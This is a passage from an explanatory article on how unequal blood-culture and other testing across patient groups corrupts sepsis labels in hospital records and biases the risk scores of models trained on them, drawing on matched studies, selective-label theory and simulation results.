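Matching helps estimate undertesting, but developers usually train models on all the visits they have, where the raw differences remain. Many researchers develop models with MIMIC-IV, a public database from the same Boston hospital. Chang and colleagues (2022) measured the raw differences in this database by comparing 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients, without adjusting for anything.

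| Test | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Metabolic panel | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| Troponin | 8.7% | 8.6% |

All of these differences except the one for troponin were statistically significant. A model trained on these records would learn from 14% fewer cultures per admission for Black patients than for White patients, for reasons that include age and severity of illness as well as any bias. This comparison does not independently confirm the matched study, because half of that study used the same hospital's records.

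### What else could explain the gap

Matching on four characteristics leaves out much of what a doctor sees, such as temperature, blood pressure and chronic disease. Temperature matters especially for whether a patient gets a blood culture. In *Deficits in blood culture collection in the emergency department*, Berninghausen, Schwab and colleagues (2024) studied 1,143 patients admitted through the emergency departments of three German hospitals and discharged with a diagnosis of sepsis. Of those with a temperature of 38°C or more, 6% had no blood culture in the emergency department, compared with 24% of those with a temperature from 36°C to just under 38°C.

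A small difference in fever rates could therefore produce the whole gap in culture rates in Boston. Suppose doctors take cultures from 40% of feverish patients and 5% of the rest, regardless of race. If 15% of the matched White patients and 12.5% of the matched Black patients had a fever, the culture rates would be 10.3% and 9.4%, almost exactly the observed figures. Nobody has shown that fever differed in this way, but the study did not match patients on temperature, so it can't rule this out.

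Matching on more characteristics would not necessarily give a better answer, because each one makes exact matches harder to find and some reflect past care. For example, a patient who has seen few doctors will have fewer recorded diagnoses and would be matched with healthier people. Chang and colleagues kept their list short for this reason.

Matching on just four characteristics still left many visits unmatched. The matched data include 51.0% of Black patients' visits and 19.3% of White patients' visits in Boston, and 69.2% and 16.1% in Michigan. The Boston hospital admitted 50.9% of White patients across all visits but 37.7% in the matched visits, while the rate for Black patients changed only from 35.9% to 35.0%. The matched study therefore compares a large part of the Black patients with the White patients who most resembled them. It gives no estimate for the other half of Black patients'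 visits in Boston, whose combinations of age, complaint and urgency were too unusual to match. If seriously ill patients more often have unusual complaints, these visits could include much of the sepsis.

### When the triage score is part of the problem

Matching patients on the triage score assumes that nurses give equally ill patients the same score. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which Black patients received less urgent scores than clinically similar White patients.

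Suppose a nurse gives a Black patient a score of 3 and an equally ill White patient a 2. Exact matching on the score will pair the Black patient with a less ill White patient who also scored 3. The Black patient needs more tests than that White patient, so equal testing rates would hide undertesting, and a measured gap would understate its extent.

Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the triage score and got similar results. This suggests that nurses gave similar scores to Black and White patients of the same age, sex and complaint, but it does not show that the scores were right. If the Black patients were sicker but nurses rated them as equally urgent, both versions of the analysis would understate the gap.

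Differences in hospital admission also make the testing gaps harder to interpret. The Boston hospital's admission rate was 2.7 percentage points lower for Black patients than for matched White patients. Some of the testing gaps narrowed when the researchers compared admitted patients only with admitted patients, and discharged patients only with discharged patients. This may be partly because patients who stay in hospital have more routine blood tests. But doctors also admit patients because of abnormal results. If a doctor skips the metabolic panel, misses the kidney failure and sends the patient home, the missing test looks ordinary in a comparison among discharged patients. A narrower gap among admitted or discharged patients therefore does not necessarily mean less bias.

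### Too few tests for one group or too many for the other

Even if a gap in testing remains after every adjustment, the reason could be that doctors test White patients too much. Ellenbogen and colleagues looked for unnecessary CT scans, endoscopies and cardiac stress tests, but not blood tests, in 3,683,055 emergency visits and hospital stays in Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and North Carolina from 2016 to 2018. All the patients left with a symptom as their main diagnosis: nausea or vomiting, abdominal pain, chest pain or fainting. American coding rules allow this only when doctors have found nothing more specific, so any relevant test these patients had presumably found no cause.

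Among patients sent home from the emergency department, the odds of having such a test were 26% lower for Black patients than for White patients (odds ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.72 to 0.75). The odds are the number of patients with a test divided by the number without. At this ratio, if 35% of White patients had a test, about 28% of comparable Black patients would have had one. The analysis compared patients within the same hospital and adjusted for insurance type and average income in the patient's area. The gap was smaller for patients who stayed for observation (0.92) and absent for admitted patients (1.00).

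Among patients sent home, the difference was much smaller at older ages, with an odds ratio of 0.72 for those under 65 and 0.93 for those aged 65 or over. Sepsis is mainly a disease of older people, and the median age in the German study was 75, so the figure for all ages probably overstates the difference among older patients, who matter most for sepsis labels.

Ellenbogen and colleagues conclude that White patients may have more unnecessary tests and Black patients may have more missed diagnoses. They cite studies that support both conclusions. In a review of 59 studies of low-value care, White patients received more of it for 43% of the outcomes and minority patients for 12%, with no difference for the rest. Several studies found more missed heart attacks and missed appendicitis in Black emergency patients than in White ones. A national survey covering 2005 to 2016 found that Black patients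 were 10% less likely to be admitted to hospital and 1.3 times as likely to die in the emergency department or hospital.

The design also leaves out visits in which a scan finds appendicitis, because appendicitis then becomes the patient's main diagnosis. As a check, the researchers selected patients by their complaint on arrival instead of their final diagnosis and found a gap of similar size. They had no triage scores, so they couldn't compare patients whom nurses had rated as equally urgent.

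The pattern is more mixed for imaging in children. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Diagnostic Imaging*, which covers American children's hospitals from 2016 to 2019, Black children were less likely than White children to have imaging in 15 of 26 diagnostic groups, more likely in 4, and equally likely in 7.

Overtesting White patients and undertesting Black patients would both make sepsis look more common in the records among White patients, relative to Black patients, than it is. An unnecessary culture can help to create a false sepsis label, as with the trauma patient whose bleeding damaged the kidneys, while too few cultures would leave some real sepsis unrecorded. To correct this, doctors would need to order fewer cultures for White patients in the first case and more for Black patients in the second.

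### Sex, age and hospitals outside the United States

*Factors associated with blood culture sampling for adult acute care hospital patients* (Bamber, Fahy and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies published between 2013 and early 2024. Fever and other signs of serious infection most consistently influenced whether a patient had a blood culture, appearing in 11 of the studies. In three studies, including the German one and a study of Swiss hospitals, men were more likely than women to have a culture or to have enough samples taken. Older patients were also more likely to have a culture.

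Only one of the 15 studies reported a difference by ethnicity. In that study, of US patients under observation for skin and soft tissue infections, White patients were more likely to have a culture. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, so the number of studies that agree is weak evidence. Their list of patient factors does not include language or insurance.

Cultures are missing often enough that testing rates could differ between patient groups. Bamber and colleagues cite studies in which as few as a third of hospital patients with suspected severe infection had a sample taken when antibiotics started. They also describe reasons for skipping cultures that are unrelated to the patient, such as lack of time, uncertainty about guidelines and the belief that cultures add little when the source of infection is known.

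The German study gives the clearest detail on sex differences. Of the patients with sepsis, 16% of men and 19% of women had no blood culture in the emergency department, a difference that could be due to chance. A stricter standard required at least two sets of samples before antibiotics, and 27% of women met it, compared with 33% of men. After adjusting for temperature, blood pressure and other factors, Berninghausen and colleagues estimated that women's odds of inadequate sampling were 1.53 times men's.

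This difference would probably change few Sepsis-3 labels, because the rule needs no more than one culture order. It would matter more for labels that require a positive result, since a single set is less likely to detect the germ. The 17% of patients with no culture in the emergency department are a bigger problem for the rule. Unless they had a culture later on a ward, a version that accepts only blood cultures would label them as not septic, even though their doctors diagnosed sepsis.

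Testing differed more between hospitals than between the sexes. All three German hospitals took at least one set of samples from 82% or 83% of patients, but one took two or more sets from 78% and another from 30%. If two groups, such as women and men, went to the hospitals in different proportions, pooled records would show a gap in testing between them even if every doctor treated both groups alike. Matching patients within each hospital, as in Boston and Michigan, avoids this.

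In children, the difference between the sexes may be reversed. Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* summarizes a 2025 study of about 340,000 visits to one American children's emergency department. Girls received less urgent triage scores than boys, but doctors were more likely to order laboratory tests for them. Girls were less likely to be admitted after those tests. The researchers suggest this could reflect overtreatment, or care given in the emergency department instead of on a ward. Black and Hispanic children also received less urgent triage scores than White children, and were less likely to be admitted even with the same score.

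### Language and insurance

In the same study, the link between language and admission differed by race, which makes it hard to generalize about language. Among White patients, those whose families used a Portuguese interpreter were less likely to be admitted than English speakers, while among Black patients they were more likely to be admitted. Because these differences are in admission and come from a hospital with an unusually large Portuguese-speaking community, they are weak evidence about how often cultures are taken elsewhere.

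Insurance does not explain the racial gap in scans that Ellenbogen and colleagues found. Among patients under 65 on Medicaid, the odds ratio for getting a scan was 0.72 for Black patients sent home from the emergency department, almost the same as in the full comparison. Evidence on how insurance and language affect blood testing for sepsis comes mainly from a study of lactate, and that study has a more basic limitation.

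### Why studies of septic patients miss the untested

Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied lactate testing in 15,601 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. After adjusting for illness severity and other factors, they found that Black patients had slightly higher odds than White patients of having a lactate test on the first day, with an odds ratio of 1.19 (1.06 to 1.34). The odds did not differ significantly among Asian, Hispanic and White patients, between women and men, or between patients with limited English and those who spoke it well.

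In repeat testing, women had 6% fewer lactate measurements for the time they spent in intensive care, and patients with private insurance had 7% more. Rates did not differ significantly by race or English proficiency.

The first result does not necessarily contradict the evidence of undertesting, because all the patients in the study met the Sepsis-3 criteria and so had a culture order and antibiotics. This excluded septic patients whose doctors never suspected infection. The study can therefore show how doctors monitor patients they suspect of having an infection, but not whether they suspect infection equally often in different groups.

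An invented example shows how misleading the selection can be. Two groups each have 100 septic patients, 60 with clear signs and 40 with vague ones. Doctors take cultures from everyone with clear signs, and from 30 of the patients with vague signs in group A and 10 in group B. In both groups, doctors measure lactate in 90% of the patients with clear signs and 50% of the cultured patients with vague signs. Patients without a culture have no lactate test.

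| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with a culture, labeled septic | 90 | 70 |
| Labeled patients with a lactate test | 54 + 15 = 69 | 54 + 5 = 59 |
| Lactate testing among labeled patients | 77% | 84% |
| Lactate testing among all septic patients | 69% | 59% |

A study of labeled patients would find that group B had more lactate tests, although doctors tested fewer of its septic patients. This is because the labeled patients in group B are more likely to have clear signs. Even perfect adjustment for how clear the signs are would wrongly make the two groups look equal, because the study would leave out the septic patients without labels, 30 in group B and 10 in group A.

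Black patients may have needed more lactate tests because they were sicker on arrival in intensive care, but it is not known whether this explains the odds ratio of 1.19. The median first-day lactate was 2.5 millimoles per litre in non-White patients and 2.2 in White patients, although both groups had a median SOFA score of 6. The study's table of patients lists no missing first-day lactate values among the 15,601, which is hard to reconcile with an analysis of who had the test and who did not.

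### Time to antibiotics

Studies of delays in treatment also start from patients whom doctors suspected of having sepsis. *Assessment of racial, ethnic, and sex-based disparities in time-to-antibiotics* (Pak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) covers 48,263 patients at five Massachusetts hospitals from 2015 to 2022. Each had blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics within 24 hours of arrival, plus evidence of organ dysfunction or shock. The table gives the median time in minutes to the first antibiotic.

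| | Sepsis | Septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 202 | 159 |
| Men | 188 | 141 |
| Black patients | 212 | 157 |
| White patients | 193 | 147 |

The delays persisted after adjustment for vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, language and the source of infection. Among patients with sepsis, the odds of waiting three to six hours for antibiotics, rather than less than three, were 1.15 times as high for women as for men and 1.23 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Among patients with septic shock, women were more likely to die than men, and the time to antibiotics did not explain the difference. Race and ethnicity were not associated with deaths from sepsis without shock.

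Children may show a similar difference by sex. Kandil, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Younger age and female gender are associated with delayed antibiotics*, reported longer antibiotic delays for girls and for younger children at one American hospital, again among patients with a culture, antibiotics and a sepsis diagnosis. *Triage Temperature and Timeliness of Sepsis Interventions in a Pediatric Emergency Department* (2025) reports no significant difference by sex, race or ethnicity, but the study included only 385 children, too few to rule out delays as small as those in Massachusetts.

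Differences also seem to fade once patients reach intensive care. *The impact of ethnic background on ICU care and outcome in sepsis* covers more than 17,000 patients in a database drawn from many American intensive care units, and reports similar treatment and hospital mortality across ethnic groups. Similarly, Ellenbogen and colleagues found a gap in scans among patients sent home but none among those admitted. The similarity in intensive care would also be expected if unequal recognition happened earlier, because patients sent home by the emergency department would be missing from the intensive care records.

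The same selection probably makes the Massachusetts delays look smaller than they are. The data exclude, for example, a patient who first received antibiotics 30 hours after arrival or who went home without any. The adjusted comparison also covers only patients treated within six hours. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in women or in Black patients, the longest delays in those groups are the most likely to be missing.

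## How unequal testing changes what the model learns

In the matched Boston visits, Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures than White patients. The effect of such a gap on a model's scores depends on how ill the untested patients were and whether the model's inputs reveal a patient's group. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, who defined disparate censorship and undertesting, work through this effect mathematically, then test their analysis on simulated patients whose true condition they know.

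### The label as a product

Their model has five variables:

- *x* stands for the covariates, meaning everything the prediction model receives about a patient, such as age, pulse and temperature.
- *a* is the patient's group, 0 or 1.
- *t* is 1 if a clinician tested the patient and 0 if not.
- *y* is 1 if the patient truly has the condition and 0 if not.
- *ỹ* is the label in the records.

Labeling untested patients as negative makes the recorded label ỹ the product of true sepsis status y and testing t, so ỹ = y × t. Anna and Beth both have sepsis, but only Anna was tested, so Anna's label is 1 × 1 = 1 and Beth's is 1 × 0 = 0. For a Sepsis-3 label, t must represent all the orders the definition requires.

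Chang and colleagues assume that the decision to test depends only on x and a, and that x contains every direct cause of the condition. They also assume that tests are accurate, but the same argument works for tests that can miss the condition if t is redefined to mean "tested, with a correct result".

In these symbols, disparate censorship is P₀(t = 1) ≠ P₁(t = 1), where P₀ and P₁ are probabilities within groups 0 and 1. The formula for undertesting covers every level of risk r, the probability of the condition given x. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

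∫ max(0, P₀(t = 1 | r) − P₁(t = 1 | r)) dr > 0

The integral adds up the difference between the two groups' testing probabilities over the levels of risk at which doctors test group 0 more. It ignores the levels at which they test group 1 more, so each group can be undertested relative to the other at different levels of risk.

Suppose 20% of patients in each group are at high risk. In group 0, doctors take cultures from 80% of high-risk patients and 5% of low-risk patients. In group 1, they take cultures from 60% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients. High-risk patients are undertested in group 1 and low-risk patients are undertested in group 0, even though doctors test 20% of each group overall. Overall rates can also differ without any undertesting, as the earlier culture examples showed.

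Undertesting removes sepsis labels only if some of the untested patients have sepsis. If none of the low-risk patients in group 0 have sepsis, skipping their cultures removes no sepsis labels.

### From true risk to learned risk

A model trained with the log loss estimates the share of "sepsis" labels among patients with the same inputs. Suppose for now that the inputs include the group. A label is positive only if the patient has sepsis and a clinician tested for it, so

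P(ỹ = 1 | x, a) = P(y = 1 | x, a) × P(t = 1 | y = 1, x, a)

The last factor is the testing probability among patients who have sepsis. If the decision to test depends only on x and a, septic and non-septic patients with the same x and a have the same chance of a test, and the equation becomes

learned risk = true risk × testing probability

The table applies this to 10,000 invented patients in each group, all with the same measurements.

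| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True sepsis cases (6%) | 600 | 600 |
| Testing probability | 90% | 75% |
| Cases labeled "sepsis" | 540 | 450 |
| Learned risk | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Alert at a 5% threshold | Yes | No |

The two groups are equally ill, but the software sends an alert for everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. The hospital has in effect set a different threshold for each group. A group 0 patient sets off an alert at a true risk of 5.6% (0.05 ÷ 0.90), and a group 1 patient at 6.7% (0.05 ÷ 0.75).

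Comparing the two groups' AUCs would not reveal this. If every patient in group 1 has a 75% chance of being tested, all their scores shrink by the same factor, so their order and the AUC within the group stay the same. The errors appear when patients are compared across groups. A group 1 patient with a true risk of 7% gets a score of 5.25%, below the 5.4% for a group 0 patient with a true risk of 6%.

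The model can also change the order of patients within a group if their chances of being tested differ. Suppose patients with clear signs have a true risk of 8% and a 90% chance of a test, while patients with vague signs have a true risk of 10% and a 30% chance. Their learned risks are 7.2% and 3%, so the model ranks the higher-risk patients lower. This can't happen if the chance of a test rises with true risk or stays the same, because the learned risk is the product of the two and so rises with true risk as well.

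### Adding patients wrongly counted as septic

The product rule assumes that every positive label is right. Sepsis-3 also labels some patients who have organ failure from another cause, such as the trauma patient with blood loss. The formula then needs a second term:

learned risk = r × e₁ + (1 − r) × e₀ × f

Here r is the true risk of sepsis, e₁ is the testing probability among patients with sepsis, and e₀ is the testing probability among patients without it. The chance that a tested patient without sepsis gets a sepsis label is f.

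Suppose doctors still test 90% and 75% of the septic patients in the two groups, but only 10% and 8% of the non-septic patients, and that f is 20%. Group 0 gains 188 false labels, for a total of 728 sepsis labels and a learned risk of 7.3%. Group 1 gains about 150 false labels, for a total of about 600 and a learned risk of 6.0%. Group 0's recorded rate is too high. Group 1's now equals its true rate, but only because the false labels offset the 150 septic patients who were missed. An alert threshold of 7% would still flag only group 0, but more testing in group 1 would now make its learned risk less accurate.

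About a quarter of the labels in this example are false. Studies of patients treated for sepsis have found similar errors at widely varying rates. *Likelihood of infection in patients with presumed sepsis* reports that up to 43% of patients treated for sepsis on admission to intensive care were unlikely to have had an infection. *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics* (Bae, Smith and Monogue, 2022) found no bacterial infection in 35.9% of 218 emergency patients who received antibiotics for suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of the Diagnosis and Antibiotic Therapy of Sepsis* used the Sepsis-3 criteria and counted 14 misdiagnoses among 91 patients (15%) in a Hungarian emergency department. The value of f can also differ between groups, for example if one has more chronic kidney disease.

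### How a model tells the groups apart

The gap between 5.4% and 4.5% appears only if the inputs distinguish the groups. If they don't, the training data contain 20,000 indistinguishable patients with 990 sepsis labels, and the model gives each patient a risk of 4.95%. At a 5% threshold nobody gets an alert. This treats both groups alike, but group 0 is worse off because it loses its alerts, and group 1 still gets none.

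A few routine measurements can contain information about a patient's race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the recorded race of American intensive care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They matched 844 Black with 844 White patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The best model reached an AUC of 0.74, and 0.71 among patients with sepsis. Pulse oximeter readings were the most informative. Models using saturation from the pulse oximeter reached an AUC of about 0.72, compared with 0.60 for saturation measured in arterial blood. This difference is consistent with the pulse oximeter's known errors in patients with darker skin.

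Even an imperfect proxy for group can create a gap in how many patients are flagged. Suppose an input identifies the correct group for 70% of patients in each group (an AUC of 0.70). The model then learns a risk of 5.13% for patients the input places in group 0 and 4.77% for those it places in group 1. The 5% threshold flags 7,000 patients in group 0 and 3,000 in group 1.

A developer might respond by removing the proxy. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) examines when this helps. Its main example is a model that predicts crime from arrest records. People in heavily policed areas are more likely to be arrested for the same behavior, so adding neighborhood as an input improves predictions of arrests but can worsen predictions of crime.

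They prove that dropping an input reduces the average squared error or leaves it unchanged if the predictions made with that input have zero or negative covariance with the true outcome once the other inputs are fixed. The invented sepsis example meets this condition because group is unrelated to true risk there. With group as an input, the errors are 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points, so the average squared error is 1.31. Without it, the error is 1.05 percentage points for everyone, and the average squared error is 1.10. In real sepsis data, a proxy for race, such as a chronic illness that is more common in one group, may also carry information about true risk. Checking the condition requires the true outcome, which the records lack.

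### When the ranking survives

Chang and colleagues measure harm by how well the model ranks patients, comparing the two groups on AUC and on cross-group AUC (xAUC). The xAUC is the probability that the model scores a patient with the condition from one group above a patient without it from the other, and the xAUC gap is the difference in this probability when the groups swap roles. If both the AUC gap and the xAUC gap are zero, the model ranks patients from the two groups equally well, but its predicted risks can still be too low.

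In the first case, the two groups have the same covariate distribution and the same risk at each value of x, so P₀(x) = P₁(x) and P₀(y | x) = P₁(y | x). No ranking gap can arise, even with severe undertesting, because the model cannot treat the groups differently. The 4.95% example is this case.

In the next case, the covariates differ between groups, for example because one group is older, but patients with the same covariates have the same risk. Each patient has a risk score s(x), and has the condition if the score is above a cut-off b. Doctors test everyone in group a whose score is above a testing threshold τₐ, and a small random share of the rest. Scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the average in group 1 is at least as high as in group 0. The theorem is that both gaps shrink to zero as the data grow if τ₁ ≤ τ₀, within a range of values for τ₁, or if doctors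 miss no cases. Undertesting only the lower-risk group therefore does not damage the ranking.

The reason is that the mix of patients changes with the score. Suppose everyone with a score of 6 or 7 has the condition, the higher-risk group makes up 50% of patients at score 6 and 80% at score 7, and doctors test only one of the groups at these scores.

| | Labeled positive at score 6 | Labeled positive at score 7 |
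|---|---|---|
| Doctors skip the lower-risk group | 50% | 80% |
| Doctors skip the higher-risk group | 50% | 20% |

Sicker patients still have more positive labels than healthier ones if doctors don't test the lower-risk group. But if doctors don't test the higher-risk group, sicker patients have fewer positive labels, and a model trained on those labels can rank them too low.

The remaining case is groups with the same covariates but different risks at the same x. Heart attacks, for instance, can cause different symptoms in women and men. Here the theorem requires the straight boundary for testing to be parallel to each group's straight boundary for having the condition. Doctors test a patient if θᵀx + β > 0, where θᵀx is a weighted sum of the covariates and β is a constant. A patient in group a has the condition if θₐᵀx + bₐ > 0. If θₐ = δθ for some positive number δ in each group, and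 the model has both x and a as inputs, the gaps again shrink to zero.

Parallel boundaries mean that doctors weigh signs in proportion to how strongly each indicates sepsis, even if they set the bar for testing too high. Suppose doctors give fever twice the weight of confusion. If fever is also twice as strong a sign of sepsis, they miss only the milder cases. If confusion is twice as strong a sign as fever in one group, they miss very ill patients in that group who are confused but have no fever.

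### What the simulations found

Both theorems assume perfect separation, where x determines exactly who has the condition. Sepsis is far from meeting this assumption, since two patients with nearly identical records can differ in whether they have it. Chang and colleagues kept the assumption in their simulations but violated the others. They generated 2,000 training patients with ten covariates each, trained a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) on the labels, and checked its predictions against whether each of 20,000 new patients truly had the condition. They repeated this 100 times. A patient had the condition if the risk score was above 5, and patients below the testing threshold still had a 5% chance of being tested.

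In the first experiment, doctors missed no cases in the lower-risk group and raised the testing threshold for the higher-risk group step by step. The table shows median gaps in percentage points.

| Testing threshold for the higher-risk group | Wrong labels in that group | AUC gap | xAUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0% | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 5.8 | 14.5% | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 6.2 | 37.7% | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| 7.0 | 68.3% | 5.0 | 16.6 |

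Wrong labels for one patient in seven barely changed the ranking. The gap became large only when most of the group had wrong labels. That also means most of the group had the condition, which is not true of sepsis in an emergency department. When doctors undertested the lower-risk group instead, the largest AUC gap was about 1 point and the xAUC gap stayed below 6 points.

At the strictest threshold, the undertested group had the higher AUC, at 90.0% compared with 85.0% for the fully tested group. The same model scored both groups, so the missing labels in the undertested group also distorted the scores of the fully tested group.

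These gaps depend on the small training set. Every simulated patient with the condition had at least a 5% chance of a positive label and every other patient had none, so a model that recovered those probabilities exactly would rank all the cases first, however unequal the testing was. With real sepsis, patients with the same inputs can be septic or not. In the 6% example, where this happens, unlimited data would still produce learned risks of 5.4% and 4.5%.

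For the parallel-boundary condition, the researchers rotated one group's disease boundary so that it was no longer parallel to the testing boundary. The table shows the AUC gap in percentage points when they rotated four of the ten covariates.

| Rotation | All cases tested | Testing threshold 6.2 | Testing threshold 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.2 | 2.4 | 14.3 |
| 60° | 3.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| 120° | 9.8 | 21.9 | 24.8 |
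| 180° | 13.4 | 25.1 | 26.6 |

Undertesting explains only part of the largest gap, 26.6 points. A difference between groups in how the disease appears produced a gap of 13.4 points even with complete testing. Undertesting alone produced a gap of 14.3 points at a rotation of 0°, where the theorem predicts no gap with enough data. Undertesting left so few positive labels that 2,000 records were not enough.

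### Selective labels and unlabeled positives

Outside medicine, researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where courts want to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear but cannot observe this for defendants who are detained. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the observed outcome as Y = Z × Y*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z indicates whether it was observed. This has the same form as ỹ = y × t. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) describe disparate censorship as a variant of selective labels in which developers treat missing outcomes as negative.

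Learning from positive and unlabeled data, or PU learning, uses the same kind of records. In the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a labeled example is always positive, while an unlabeled one may be positive or negative. Sepsis records fit this description if a sepsis label is always right and "no sepsis" can mean that nobody checked.

Many PU methods assume that every positive example has the same chance c of being labeled, so they estimate the true risk by dividing the learned risk by c. Dividing group 1's learned risk of 4.5% by 0.75 gives 6%, but dividing group 0's 5.4% by the same number gives 7.2%, which is too high.

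*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) replaces the constant labeling probability with a propensity score e(x), the chance that a positive example with attributes x gets a label. In one example, doctors test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. Under this assumption, the learned risk equals e(x) times the true risk, as *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) also proves.

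Labels alone cannot separate true risk from the probability of testing. A learned risk of 4.5% could come from a true risk of 6% and a testing probability of 75%, from 5% and 90%, or from 4.5% and 100%. Distinguishing between these cases requires additional information or assumptions.

Hospital records also show which patients were tested. Chang and Wiens prove that, under their assumptions, the share of positives among tested patients equals the true risk. In the simple example, 540 of 9,000 tested patients in group 0 were septic and 450 of 7,500 in group 1, which is 6% in both. But the two can differ if doctors notice signs that never reach the record, such as mottled skin, and test those patients more. If doctors test 90% of septic patients and 10% of the others, the tested patients in group 0 are 540 with sepsis and 940 without, so 36% of them are septic. Methods for correcting the labels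 have to account for this difference between tested and untested patients.

### Evidence from diseases with a measurable answer

Nobody can check the product rule directly for sepsis, but researchers can check it approximately for conditions defined by a blood test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand et al., 2026) used data from 186,449 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research project that tested everyone's blood at enrollment regardless of medical need. The condition was missing from the records of 19% of volunteers with results in the diabetes range, 32% of those in the kidney disease range and 62% of those in the anemia range.

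The missing records were not random. A model could predict from other data which people with diabetes-range results had a record. Only 20% of the tenth with the lowest predicted chance had one, compared with 98% of the highest tenth. Simple positive-unlabeled (PU) methods assume that every true case has the same chance c of being recorded, which would be badly wrong here.

Jeong and colleagues then trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, and used each to choose a tenth of the undiagnosed participants for testing. Compared with models trained on blood results, those trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes-range results, 23% fewer with kidney disease and 29% fewer with anemia. For diabetes, the whole difference was among non-White participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their undiagnosed cases, and the one trained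 on blood results found 89%. Both models found the same share of undiagnosed cases among White participants.

The model with the higher figure selected 74% of undiagnosed non-White participants for testing, and only about 3% of those selected had diabetes-range results. The models also differed in their training populations as well as their labels, since those trained on blood results learned only from people without a diagnosis and the others learned from everyone. When the researchers kept the training population the same, models trained on recorded diagnoses alone still found 8% to 20% fewer cases than models trained on both recorded and missed cases.

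For anemia, the difference in recording was reversed. Among participants with anemia-range results, 57% of non-White people and 36% of White people had a record of the condition at enrollment. A developer therefore can't assume that records always miss more illness in a minority group.

A second study, *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026), simulated 50,000 patients with a disease that worsens over time. In the early stage, a fifth of the patients were tested at half the rate of the others. This group had 34% more cases than a standard model predicted (an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.34). The invented sepsis example gives nearly the same ratio for group 1, 6% ÷ 4.5% = 1.33.

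In British records of kidney disease, the ratio was 1.55 for patients without diabetes, whom doctors tested much less often than those with diabetes. This number is less certain because the researchers estimated undiagnosed cases with a model that assumes tests are perfect and the disease never improves. Both this study and UK Biobank concern chronic diseases, which doctors have years to notice. Sepsis can kill or resolve within days, so a missed case may never enter the records.

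### The likely size of the effect in sepsis

The measured gap in culture rates allows a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose septic Black patients are 8% less likely to have a culture than septic White patients, and the label is otherwise the same for both groups. The model would then learn risks 8% lower for Black patients than for White patients at the same true risk. If a White patient scores 5.4%, an equally ill Black patient would score just under 5.0% and fall below a 5% alert threshold. Alerts would not change for patients far above or far below the threshold.

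This 8% could be too high for several reasons. Most of the patients whose cultures were skipped may not have had sepsis. A ward doctor may also order the missing culture in time for the Sepsis-3 rule to count it. And the gap may exist because White patients get unnecessary cultures, as Chang and colleagues point out about their matched comparison.

The estimate could also be too low. The gap may be concentrated among septic patients with vague signs, whom doctors are most likely to miss. Unmatched visits and biased triage scores could hide part of the difference. A Sepsis-3 label also requires more than a culture. Black patients had about 2% fewer metabolic panels than matched White patients, and if doctors skipped cultures and panels independently, the combined loss would be about 10%.

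In the earlier calculation for Boston, between 2% and 18% of sepsis labels were lost, depending on how many of the patients without a culture were septic. At a 5% threshold, losing 2% of labels would remove alerts only for patients who would otherwise have scored between 5.0% and 5.1%. Losing 18% would extend that range to 6.1%. A hospital can count how many of its patients score in each range, but it can't tell from its records what share of its labels is missing.

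## Test orders as inputs to the model

Test orders also determine which test results a model receives for each patient. A model scoring Anna and Beth two hours after arrival receives evidence of kidney and clotting trouble for Anna but none for Beth.

The gap in Beth's record also provides information. Doctors order many tests because they are worried about a patient, so a missing result often means that the doctor wasn't worried. When the absence of a value is related to the patient's condition or outcome, statisticians call it informative missingness. A model can use such gaps to predict the sepsis label, but some of its accuracy then comes from the doctor's suspicion rather than signs of illness. An alert based on that suspicion gives the doctor little new information, and a patient nobody suspects of having sepsis gets a low score.

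### How much an order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well information about a laboratory test other than its result predicts survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, and tried to predict who would be alive three years after that year ended. For each type of test, they compared models that used the result with models that used the hour and day of the week of the test and the patient's history of the same test. All the models adjusted for age, sex and race.

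Whether a patient had a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types of test (86%). For 211 of them, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and some of the strongest associations were for blood gases. The other 22 were tests that doctors order at routine checkups, such as cholesterol, and patients who had them were more likely to survive. Of the 174 tests whose timing or result helped predict survival, timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%).

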